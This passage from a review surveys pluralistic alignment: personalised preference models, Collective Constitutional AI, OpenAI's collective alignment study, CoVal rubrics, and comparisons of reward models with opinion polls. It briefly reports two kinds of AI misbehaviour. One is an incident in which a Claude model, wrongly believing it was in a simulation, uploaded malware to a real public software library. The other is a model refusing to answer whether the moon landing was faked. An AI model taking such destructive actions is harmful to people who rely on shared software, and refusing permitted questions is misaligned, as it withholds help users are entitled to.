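For normally distributed quantities like these, zero covariance means one gives no information about the other. The model is therefore right 50% of the time, whatever weight it uses. Collecting a thousand labels from the newcomer instead of ten would not help, and neither would adding a thousand panel members with the same tastes as the rest.

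Less unusual newcomers lose less. Under the same assumptions, if a newcomer always picks the response they score higher, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

where the angle is between the newcomer's weights and the nearest weights the model can express. Someone who cares only about directness is 45° away, so the model can reach 75%. For someone who values directness twice as much as warmth, the angle is about 18° and the limit is 90%. The model can predict perfectly for someone who dislikes both equally, because it only has to make the weight negative.

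Average accuracy can hide this failure. If the model predicts perfectly for 95% of users and performs at chance (50%) for the other 5%, its average is 97.5%. An affected person's own labels would eventually reveal the problem, but ten may not be enough, because a model performing at chance will get seven or more of them right about one time in six.

A more varied panel can solve the problem even if nobody on it shares the newcomer's tastes. Suppose some members value directness twice as much as warmth, with weights of (2, 1), and everyone else values them equally, with weights proportional to (1, 1). The model now needs two features to explain the labels, and it can express the newcomer's weights of (1, −1) as 2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1). The panel must also see responses in which directness and warmth vary separately, for the same reason that a choice between secular responses can't reveal religious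 preferences. Adapting to individuals therefore still requires a varied panel, because the panel determines which differences the model can learn.

### What is shared and what is personal

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) developed a very similar model at about the same time, but each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If such a model had learned only the sum of directness and warmth, everyone's weight on that sum would be 1, and the model would mispredict every choice by someone who disliked both.

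PAL, from Chen and colleagues, treats each person's ideal response as a point in an abstract space and scores real responses by how close they are to it. In one version, every person's ideal is a blend of a few prototype points learned from the panel. Barreto and colleagues point out that PAL can't represent anyone whose ideal lies outside the region between the prototypes.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, also chooses which comparisons to show a newcomer. After each answer, the program works out which weights are still plausible and looks for the pair of responses on which those weights' predictions differ most. Someone who has clearly preferred short responses would probably be asked about something else next. The researchers report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a person's weights.

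Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two networks that everyone shares. The first, called an encoder, turns a new person's labelled comparisons into a short list of numbers, or code, that describes the person. The second uses that code to score responses. This is fast because nothing is fitted for each new person, but Bose and colleagues found that the codes changed little as people supplied more labels, so accuracy hardly improved.

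In few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), from Singh and colleagues in 2025, the language model reads a person's labels as part of its prompt. Unlike the language models that Barreto and colleagues tested, it was trained on many people's examples to learn how to use such labels. Bose and colleagues describe the people in the training data as synthetic.

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a person's lasting traits from what they wanted in one conversation. A language model converts the person's past choices into lists of numbers, and the program replaces each list with the nearest entry in a shared "codebook" of personas. One person can match several entries. To predict the next choice, the model combines these entries with the current conversation, so someone who likes short answers at work could still get a longer one about a bereavement.

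| Method | Shared by everyone | Personal | What happens for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | features | weights of either sign | fit the weights |
| PReF | features | weights of either sign | choose questions, then fit the weights |
| LoRe | features | non-negative weights that add up to 1 | fit the weights |
| PAL | prototype ideals | a blend of the prototypes | fit the blend |
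| VPL | encoder and scoring network | a code | run the encoder on the labels |
| FSPO | language model | labels in the prompt | add the labels to the prompt |
| EpiPersona | codebook and scoring network | codebook entries | match the labels to entries |

Newer methods are meant to get more from each label. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible preferences for each person instead of a single set of weights, so the model can treat three conflicting labels differently from thirty consistent ones. *PerSPL* (2026) predicts which of many unlabelled responses a person would prefer, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as extra labels. If a person's few real labels are misleading, the extra labels could spread the mistake, as with the probes that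 Galatolo and Beloucif used for groups.

All these methods learn their shared part from the people in the training data. EpiPersona, for example, assigns a newcomer's choices to the nearest personas in its codebook even if none is a good match.

### Tests on real people

Many tests still use simulated people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three benchmarks. Two construct users who care about particular aspects of quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing preference models. Few public datasets contain several choices from each of many identifiable people, so tests on real people rely heavily on the same datasets, especially PRISM.

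Two research teams used PRISM to test how well several methods predict the choices of people who were not in the training data, and their results conflict. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with two sizes of Llama model:

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, smaller model | Zhang and colleagues, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 61.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
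| PAL | 59.0% | not tested | not tested |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| EpiPersona | not tested | 60.2% | 58.5% |

LoRe beat the unpersonalised model by ten points in Bose and colleagues' test, with only about four labels from each new person, but did worse than the unpersonalised model in Zhang and colleagues' test. Bose and colleagues started from a model already trained to score responses, while Zhang and colleagues started from general Llama models, and the two teams also divided the data differently. These differences could explain why accuracy was generally higher in one test, but it is less clear why they would reverse LoRe's advantage. Each team's method came first in its own test, so an independent comparison under identical conditions would be more convincing than either.

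EpiPersona's advantage is also small. With the larger model, it beat the version without personalisation by 1.4 points and VPL by 0.3, with margins of error of nearly two points. Another version of EpiPersona writes a description of what the person is likely to want and gives it to a language model that acts as judge. The judge predicted 59.4% of PRISM choices correctly with the description and 56.3% with no information about the person.

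More labels per person make the task easier. Bose and colleagues also used a dataset in which 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the workers and adapted to the other half with 50 labels each. When each training worker supplied 100 labels, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new workers' choices, compared with 60.0% for the model without personalisation. With 150 labels from each training worker, LoRe predicted 66.7% and the other model 64.3%, so more training data reduced LoRe's advantage from 6.2 percentage points to 2.4. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same two datasets and also treats half of the people as new. The Reddit data includes only 20 new workers, so even a consistent gain might not extend to people in other jobs or countries.

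Predicting people's choices only indirectly tests whether they would like the adapted responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly by adapting GPT-4o's responses to real users, and report that the adapted responses won 67% of comparisons with the default ones. Barreto and colleagues call the experiment small but interesting. A win over the default doesn't by itself show that the adaptation was personal, because some changes might please nearly everyone. Comparing each person's adapted response with one adapted to somebody else would help show how much of the improvement was personal.

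### From individuals back to a population

A model that adapts well to individuals doesn't yet represent a population, because the people who choose to personalise a chatbot may be unlike everyone else. To estimate what a population prefers, a developer could draw a random sample of it, collect perhaps 30 labels from each person and fit everyone's weights. For any new pair of responses, the predicted share of the population that prefers A is then

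share = sum of [vᵢ × sigmoid(wᵢ · [φ(A) − φ(B)])] / sum of vᵢ

Here wᵢ is person i's list of preference weights, and vᵢ is their survey weight, which is 1 for everyone in a simple random sample. The formula averages over people, as an ordinary preference model in effect does, but it also keeps each person's prediction, so the developer can see who disagrees.

The developer must still state how to turn these predictions into a decision. Suppose the predicted score gaps for three people, measured as A's score minus B's, are 0.5, 0.5 and −4. Two of the three prefer A, so A wins a majority vote. The average probability of choosing A is only 42%, because the third person would almost never choose it, so this method favours B. The average gap is −1, which favours B more strongly. All three methods are reasonable, and choosing between them raises the same questions as pooling preferences in a single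 model.

A sample of 500 people with 30 labels each would require 15,000 labels. Even with perfect predictions, the estimated share would have a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points because the sample has only 500 people. Random errors in individual weights partly cancel out across the sample, but a missing feature can shift the predictions for many people in the same direction.

The earlier model uses only the sum of directness and warmth. Suppose 70% of the population firmly likes both and 30% likes directness but dislikes warmth. For the second group, the fitted weights will be close to zero, so the model gives each of them about a 50% chance of choosing either response. When two responses differ only in warmth, it predicts that 85% of people will choose the warmer one, though the true share is 70%. This error occurs even though the sample is representative and everyone in it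 has supplied labels, because the frozen features can't represent what 30% of them want. Retraining the features on the sample's labels before fitting the final weights would give the model a chance to learn the difference.

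## Turning a panel's judgements into written rules

A preference model stores what it has learned about people as numbers, so panel members can't read it and point out its mistakes. Some developers have therefore turned a panel's judgements into written rules, such as one to present both sides of a political question, and used them to guide a language model. Constitutional AI suits this purpose because its AI judge already compares responses using written principles. A panel can supply those principles, which the AI judge then uses to produce the labels.

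### What a rule shows that labels don't

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a balanced answer about a new tax to one that takes a side. A preference model fitted to their labels scores the balanced answer about 0.85 higher. If that answer was also longer and more polite, nobody can tell from the scores which quality the model has learned to reward. Writing the rule "present both sides" commits the developer to one explanation of why people preferred the answer. A reader can then object that the rule is wrong for questions such as whether the moon landing was faked, and the developer can reword it.

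*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this openness as an advantage over relying on "opaque choices by crowdworkers". The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives a similar reason for using written principles in a public consultation: people can both contribute to them and understand them.

A rule also loses information about how people disagreed and how they weighed one quality against another. This one applies to every question about the tax, although 30 people wanted something else, and its wording doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The original labels preserve both kinds of information. For example, someone who picks a blunt, accurate answer over a kind, vague one has put accuracy first in that case. If the written rules are only "be accurate" and "be kind", the model applying them has to choose between the two.

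### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the consultation in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that the resulting language model was, to their knowledge, the first trained on principles collected from the public. Sana and colleagues later used the same principles to judge their own models.

A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them on race. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but it still left a large part of the public with little chance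 of taking part.

Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one.

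Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that new principles couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

To choose among them, the researchers used Polis's standard method, which groups people by how they vote. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

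consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its consensus is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with another statement, its overall support is also about 86%, but its consensus is only 0.67. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the first statement would enter the constitution and the second would not. Even if one group agreed unanimously, a statement failed unless at least 72.3% of the other group agreed too. The test was therefore stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

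The protection covers only minorities large and united enough to affect a group's score. Suppose 10% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement is included if they are spread evenly across the two groups, which gives it a consensus score of 0.81, but excluded if they all belong to the smaller group, which lowers the score to about 0.71. A religious minority whose members otherwise vote like other participants would therefore have little power to block a statement.

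Chance also affected the result. Each statement received about 139 votes on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group, so a statement whose true consensus was exactly at the cut-off could easily have scored 0.05 higher or lower. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close to the cut-off.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which they call the Standard constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that the training method would work equally well on both.

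Turning the statements into principles took more judgement. Three people independently merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several participants had suggested it. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction to the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledge that choosing, merging and rewording statements could all make the constitution less faithful to what participants meant.

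### How the trained model differed

About half the ideas in the Public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's Standard constitution. The Public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, plain answers and people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. The public's constitution therefore replaced only part of the human influence on its model. The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

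People who chatted with both models showed little preference between them. The difference in helpfulness was well within the margin of error. On harm, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means one wins about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it isn't clear which model did better on harm.

In a test of political opinions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' opinions than the Standard model's, even though its principles came from a representative sample of Americans. This was true for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the gap arose because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which people answering a survey seldom do. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer political questions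 the way most Americans do. A developer who used only the similarity score would conclude that consulting the public had made the model less representative.

The Public model answered some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But two of the researchers wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

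The experiment also didn't measure whether the model followed its principles, and a model can depart from a text however representative the people who wrote it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Developers have since paid more attention to the question. In March 2026 OpenAI released test scenarios meant to cover as many of its own rules as possible. In the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank says he would not claim that Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time. In one incident, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and uploaded malware to a real public software library.

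### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

The American participants approved statements without seeing the responses those statements would produce. Two people who agree that a chatbot should be "unbiased" may disagree about whether a given answer is unbiased. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which participants judged responses instead. The company used their judgements to propose changes to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

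About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained the ranking. Three of the responses were written to reflect different views of the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

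OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI also accepts that a sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to many different rankings, depending on who interprets it.

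The researchers looked for possible changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and explanations and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as the importance participants would attach to indirect signs that a user was suicidal. The automated version can cover a much larger panel than a person could, but its proposals are fitted to how one model interprets the text, and another model might interpret the new wording differently.

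OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives three examples of what happened to the proposals:

- *Adopted.* The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
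- *Refused.* Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- *Deferred.* A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this, but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

The adopted example clarifies an existing rule, while the refused one would have changed company policy. These are only some of the proposals, so we can't tell from them how often participants changed OpenAI's mind. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules, which developers and users can't override.

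Participants never saw the final wording of the rules. Someone who ranks a campaign speech above a refusal to write one may think a chatbot should write speeches for any politician, or may have found this particular speech harmless. Even if they explain their ranking, an explanation of one example may not show whether they would accept a broad rule or only a narrow one. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant, and that finding out would require asking them about the proposed change and its effects.

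### Criteria written for one prompt

A rule that applies to only one prompt requires less guesswork. In the same study, participants also rated six criteria for judging the responses to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these criteria into a dataset of rubrics, which had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria after cleaning.

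It comes in two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict, and averages about 15 per prompt. For each criterion a response meets, it earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. Participants didn't see one another's additions, so only the author rated each one. An addition that its author rated at 10 is therefore also worth 10 points, which gives an individual's idea considerable influence.

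The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites negative criteria as positive ones and merges those that have the same meaning. It then selects the mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. A response's score is the share of the selected criteria it meets.

Both the averaging and the requirement for compatibility favour dominant views. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "take a clear position", with four giving it 8 and 12 giving it −8. The average is −4, so the criterion is rewritten as "do not take a clear position" with a rating of 4. If it is one of the four criteria selected, the rubric penalises the response that a quarter of the people wanted. A few people with strong feelings can outweigh a larger number with weak ones, but such mixed ratings will seldom average high enough for the criterion to be selected.

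One published example uses a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The positively rated criteria in the full version included keeping to economics without moral or religious commentary, covering the effects on gender equality, and giving relevant Islamic context. Of these three, the core version keeps only the one on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

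Readers can at least see the written criteria and challenge them. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Another requires a neutral tone without personal opinions. A religious parent might object to the first, and anyone might wonder whether the two are compatible. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion and checking whether this changes which language model scores best, which would not be possible with an ordinary preference model because it has no separate criteria.

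### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

To test the rubrics, the researchers brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. For each of 140 of the prompts, they used three new sets of comparisons between the response that participants had originally ranked highest, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

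When two responses had different rubric scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, for both versions of the rubrics and both groups of people. But when the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full rubrics ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the averaged ranking, and the core rubrics 76%.

The second figure is higher because averaging removes individual disagreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, and the rubric favours the majority's choice in 75% of pairs. It then predicts individual choices correctly this often:

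0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

In this example, even rubrics that always matched the majority would predict only 70% of individual choices, because 30% of people disagree with the majority each time. The figure of about 75% therefore measures how well the rubrics recover the crowd's overall ranking, not the share of people they represent.

The rubrics did less well on the original responses, matching the crowd's order for 61% of pairs in the full version and 58% in the core version, even though the same participants had supplied the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare. The rubrics may have done worse because the original responses expressed different views, whereas the later ones were all versions of a single popular response. Rubrics may work better for identifying a more thorough answer than for predicting which view people favour.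 The crowd's order was probably also more reliable in the follow-up, since up to about 40 new people could have judged each prompt, compared with an average of about 17 in the original study.

A rubric that works well as a test may still be unsafe to train on. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for meeting the criteria might produce long responses that address each one only superficially.

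### Who has the final say

In both companies' exercises, employees decided how the public's views would enter the text. OpenAI says it reviewed proposals internally partly because participants judged one conversation at a time, so they weren't asked to consider what would happen if millions of people used the model in the same way. A tailored political message may look harmless until a campaign sends a different one to every voter. Reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and which other changes the company was already making.

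The point about scale is a good reason not to convert rankings directly into rules. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to decide alone, because the company could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. Product plans are also a different kind of reason from a danger to the public, and an outsider can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave each. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

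The normal procedure gives the public a similar role. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one input, alongside problems found internally, changes in policy and new products. The text keeps changing after a panel has given its views. The prompts in the 2025 study covered the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company revised the guidance on relationships with teenage users and on questions with false premises in August 2026. Agreement with the earlier version is weak evidence of how the same people would judge the new passages.

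Anthropic consulted experts on its current constitution, an 84-page document published in January 2026. The Harvard Gazette reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, and that those consulted included law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, observed that Anthropic doesn't claim the document is a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed". By not claiming this, Anthropic avoids what Coyne calls misattribution, but it still has the final say.

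*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes moving part of that decision outside the companies. The American government would choose 100 people at random for a two-year council. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions, and AI companies would have to train models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit constitutions, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained on each submission behave.

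Companies could still refuse and give up the contracts. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, expects few to do so and thinks other customers would also come to prefer models that meet the council's standard. Making the contents of these documents compulsory would be harder because, as Frazier points out, regulating them raises First Amendment problems.

Unlike the panels in the earlier exercises, the council would have real authority over one decision. Allowing three constitutions would also leave some room for disagreement. But members could only choose among texts that others had written, so if every submission took the same approach to political questions, the council couldn't choose a different one. Later councils could amend the texts, which would help. Many people couldn't accept a two-year post, so the council would also have the self-selection problem of citizens'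 assemblies.

As of early October 2026, neither company seems to have published a newer exercise of this kind, and the more ambitious ideas are still proposals. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. It would deal with how fast companies develop AI, so the wording of a model's rules would still need a separate panel.

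## Checking a preference model against opinion surveys

Pollsters have asked large, carefully sampled groups of people thousands of questions about politics, religion and family life. Researchers can run the same questions through a preference model and see whose answers its scores most resemble. The test needs no new labels, and it works even if nobody outside the company knows who was on the panel.

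### From a survey question to a similarity score

Researchers first tried this on language models, where they could read off the probability of each answer directly. A preference model outputs only scores, so Elle adds a conversion. Her version of the test has five steps, each with its own assumption:

1. *Write the prompts.* A program joins the question, the list of options and one of the options as the answer. This treats a phrase such as "a somewhat good thing" as if it were a chatbot's response, although preference models learn mostly from longer ones.
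2. *Score every option except "refused".* Leaving out refusals means the test can't show whether the model favours declining to answer.
3. *Turn the scores into shares.* Elle's exponential conversion, introduced earlier, assumes that gaps between scores reflect how people divide.
4. *Work out how each group answered.* The survey's own weights correct for people it under-sampled. This assumes that the respondents are typical of their group.
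5. *Compare the two distributions.* The similarity score is an average over all the questions, so a question about automation counts as much as one about abortion.

The third assumption is especially doubtful. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question divide 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A preference model that scores the options 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 has a similarity of 0.97 with the group. A second model with scores four times as large ranks the options in the same order, but it gives the first option 86% of the total, and its similarity falls to 0.72. Best-of-N sampling would pick the same option with either model. The size of the gaps between scores depends partly on training, since labels that rarely conflict push scores further apart.

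### What the first tests found

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls and the answers given by 60 American demographic groups. In 2023 they tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

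Models trained only to predict text came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. None of the models matched people over 65 well. The labellers' ages can't be the only cause, because the models trained only to predict text had no labellers and also matched older people poorly. Nobody over 65 answered OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labellers, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that the data and labellers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

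The study also showed that a model can lean towards a group and still match its answers poorly. One of the human-feedback models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. It was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but its similarity with liberals was only 0.72. An OpenAI model without human feedback, ada, scored 0.80 with liberals because its answers were more spread out, as liberals' answers are.

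Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

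Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer moved it towards that country's opinions, but sometimes much too far. When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view held by about 31% of Russians. When the questions were translated into Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

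Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, so the results may not be due to the feedback coming mostly from North Americans. Another possible explanation is that most of the text the model had learned from was in English.

Researchers still use this kind of comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies it to public opinion in Asia, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) applies it to language models adapted to demographic groups.

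### Seven preference models and 60 groups

Elle applied the language-model test to preference models. In 2024 she ran seven public ones that did well on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a preference model picks the better response. She compared the scores they gave with how 60 groups, defined by 12 traits such as age, income and religion, answered 493 OpinionQA questions. She also used PRISM, with the distance measure for options that have no natural order.

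The similarity scores depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, similarity with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia 7B. A smaller Pythia model from the same developer scored 0.83. As the example of the two scales shows, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are closer to the public's.

The order of the groups was more stable. For each model, Elle ranked the groups by how closely it matched them, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.67. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but much less so for ethnicity (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Southerners and people with less formal education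 ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme politics ranked low. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were mostly lower, ranging from 0.08 to 0.66.

Elle considers the order of groups more important than the level of similarity, because reinforcement learning depends on how a preference model ranks responses. This is only partly right, because the size of the score gaps also affects behaviour when training penalises drift from the starting model. Ranking groups by similarity is also different from ranking responses, so two models could put the groups in the same order while favouring different answers.

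The stable order also has a simpler explanation. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 43 language models and found that their answers were on average no closer to Americans' answers than to an even spread over the options. How evenly each group's answers were spread could explain which groups a model matched best, whatever the model's training data. For example, a model that spreads its answers evenly over four options has a similarity of 0.93 with a group whose answers split 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but only 0.63 with one whose answers split 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The order of the groups would be the same for every such model, even though none of them favours any answer.

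Nobody seems to have checked whether this accounts for Elle's result. An easy test would be to add an even spread as an eighth "model" and see whether it ranks the groups in a similar order.

Elle then tried to steer the preference models towards each group by adding text to the prompt in one of three ways:

- a short description, such as "I was born as a female";
- an instruction to answer as a member of the group;
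- a survey question about the trait, followed by the group's answer.

The steered scores differed from the unsteered ones by a statistically significant but small amount, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, and in most cases the models matched the target group better without the added text. In most of her statistical tests on two of the models, steering also made them less likely to favour a sentence that contradicted a stereotype. In most of the tests on a third model, it made that model more likely to favour one. So adding a group's name to the prompt is not a dependable way to make a preference model represent that group.

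### Agreement with people's own choices

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoid the conversion from scores to shares. They take the responses that PRISM participants compared and count how often a preference model picks the same one as the participant:

agreement for a group = matching choices / all comparisons by members of the group

They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. They tested nine preference models on nine traits. Depending on the model, the gap was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

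The figures for religion look worst partly because PRISM has ten religious categories, some of them probably very small. If each group made 100 comparisons, the standard error of its agreement rate would be about five points, so the highest and lowest of the ten rates could easily differ by ten points by chance. One model had a gap of 10.1 points for religion that was not statistically significant, while smaller gaps for location were significant for eight of the nine models. These tests may also overstate certainty, because they treat several choices by one person as independent. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group's agreement rate may be low because its members happened to compare responses of similar quality.

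In another test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then had a preference model score the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. Answers written as an American averaged −5.3, compared with −6.1 for a Latin American. These differences could reflect how the language models portray each group as much as how the preference model scores that group's opinions. Any test that uses simulated respondents has this problem.

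### A repair that evens out the scores

Li and colleagues also propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of these simulated answers, written as members of different groups, where the preference model's scores differ markedly. Further training then minimises

(1 − λ) × average of [r(A) − r(B)]² + λ × (squared change in the model's parameters)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and λ sets how strongly the training preserves the original model. Training leaves the model unchanged if λ is 1, while a model that gives every response the same score would be a perfect solution if λ is 0.

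They tried it on two small preference models:

| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (percentage points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Mean squared score difference | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Benchmark: ordinary chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Benchmark: difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Benchmark: safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
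| Benchmark: reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The gap between groups shrank by more than 40%, but the models became worse at picking good responses in every category. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. If a model agrees with one group 70% of the time and another 60%, replacing it with random guesses removes the gap but lowers agreement with both groups. Here, Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had matched poorly and fell slightly for some of the others. They chose the best λ using the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

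The repair uses no labels from the groups it is meant to help. It makes the preference model score different viewpoints more equally, which may suit a question about faith but is a mistake when the viewpoints differ on whether a vaccine works.

### The same labels on different base models

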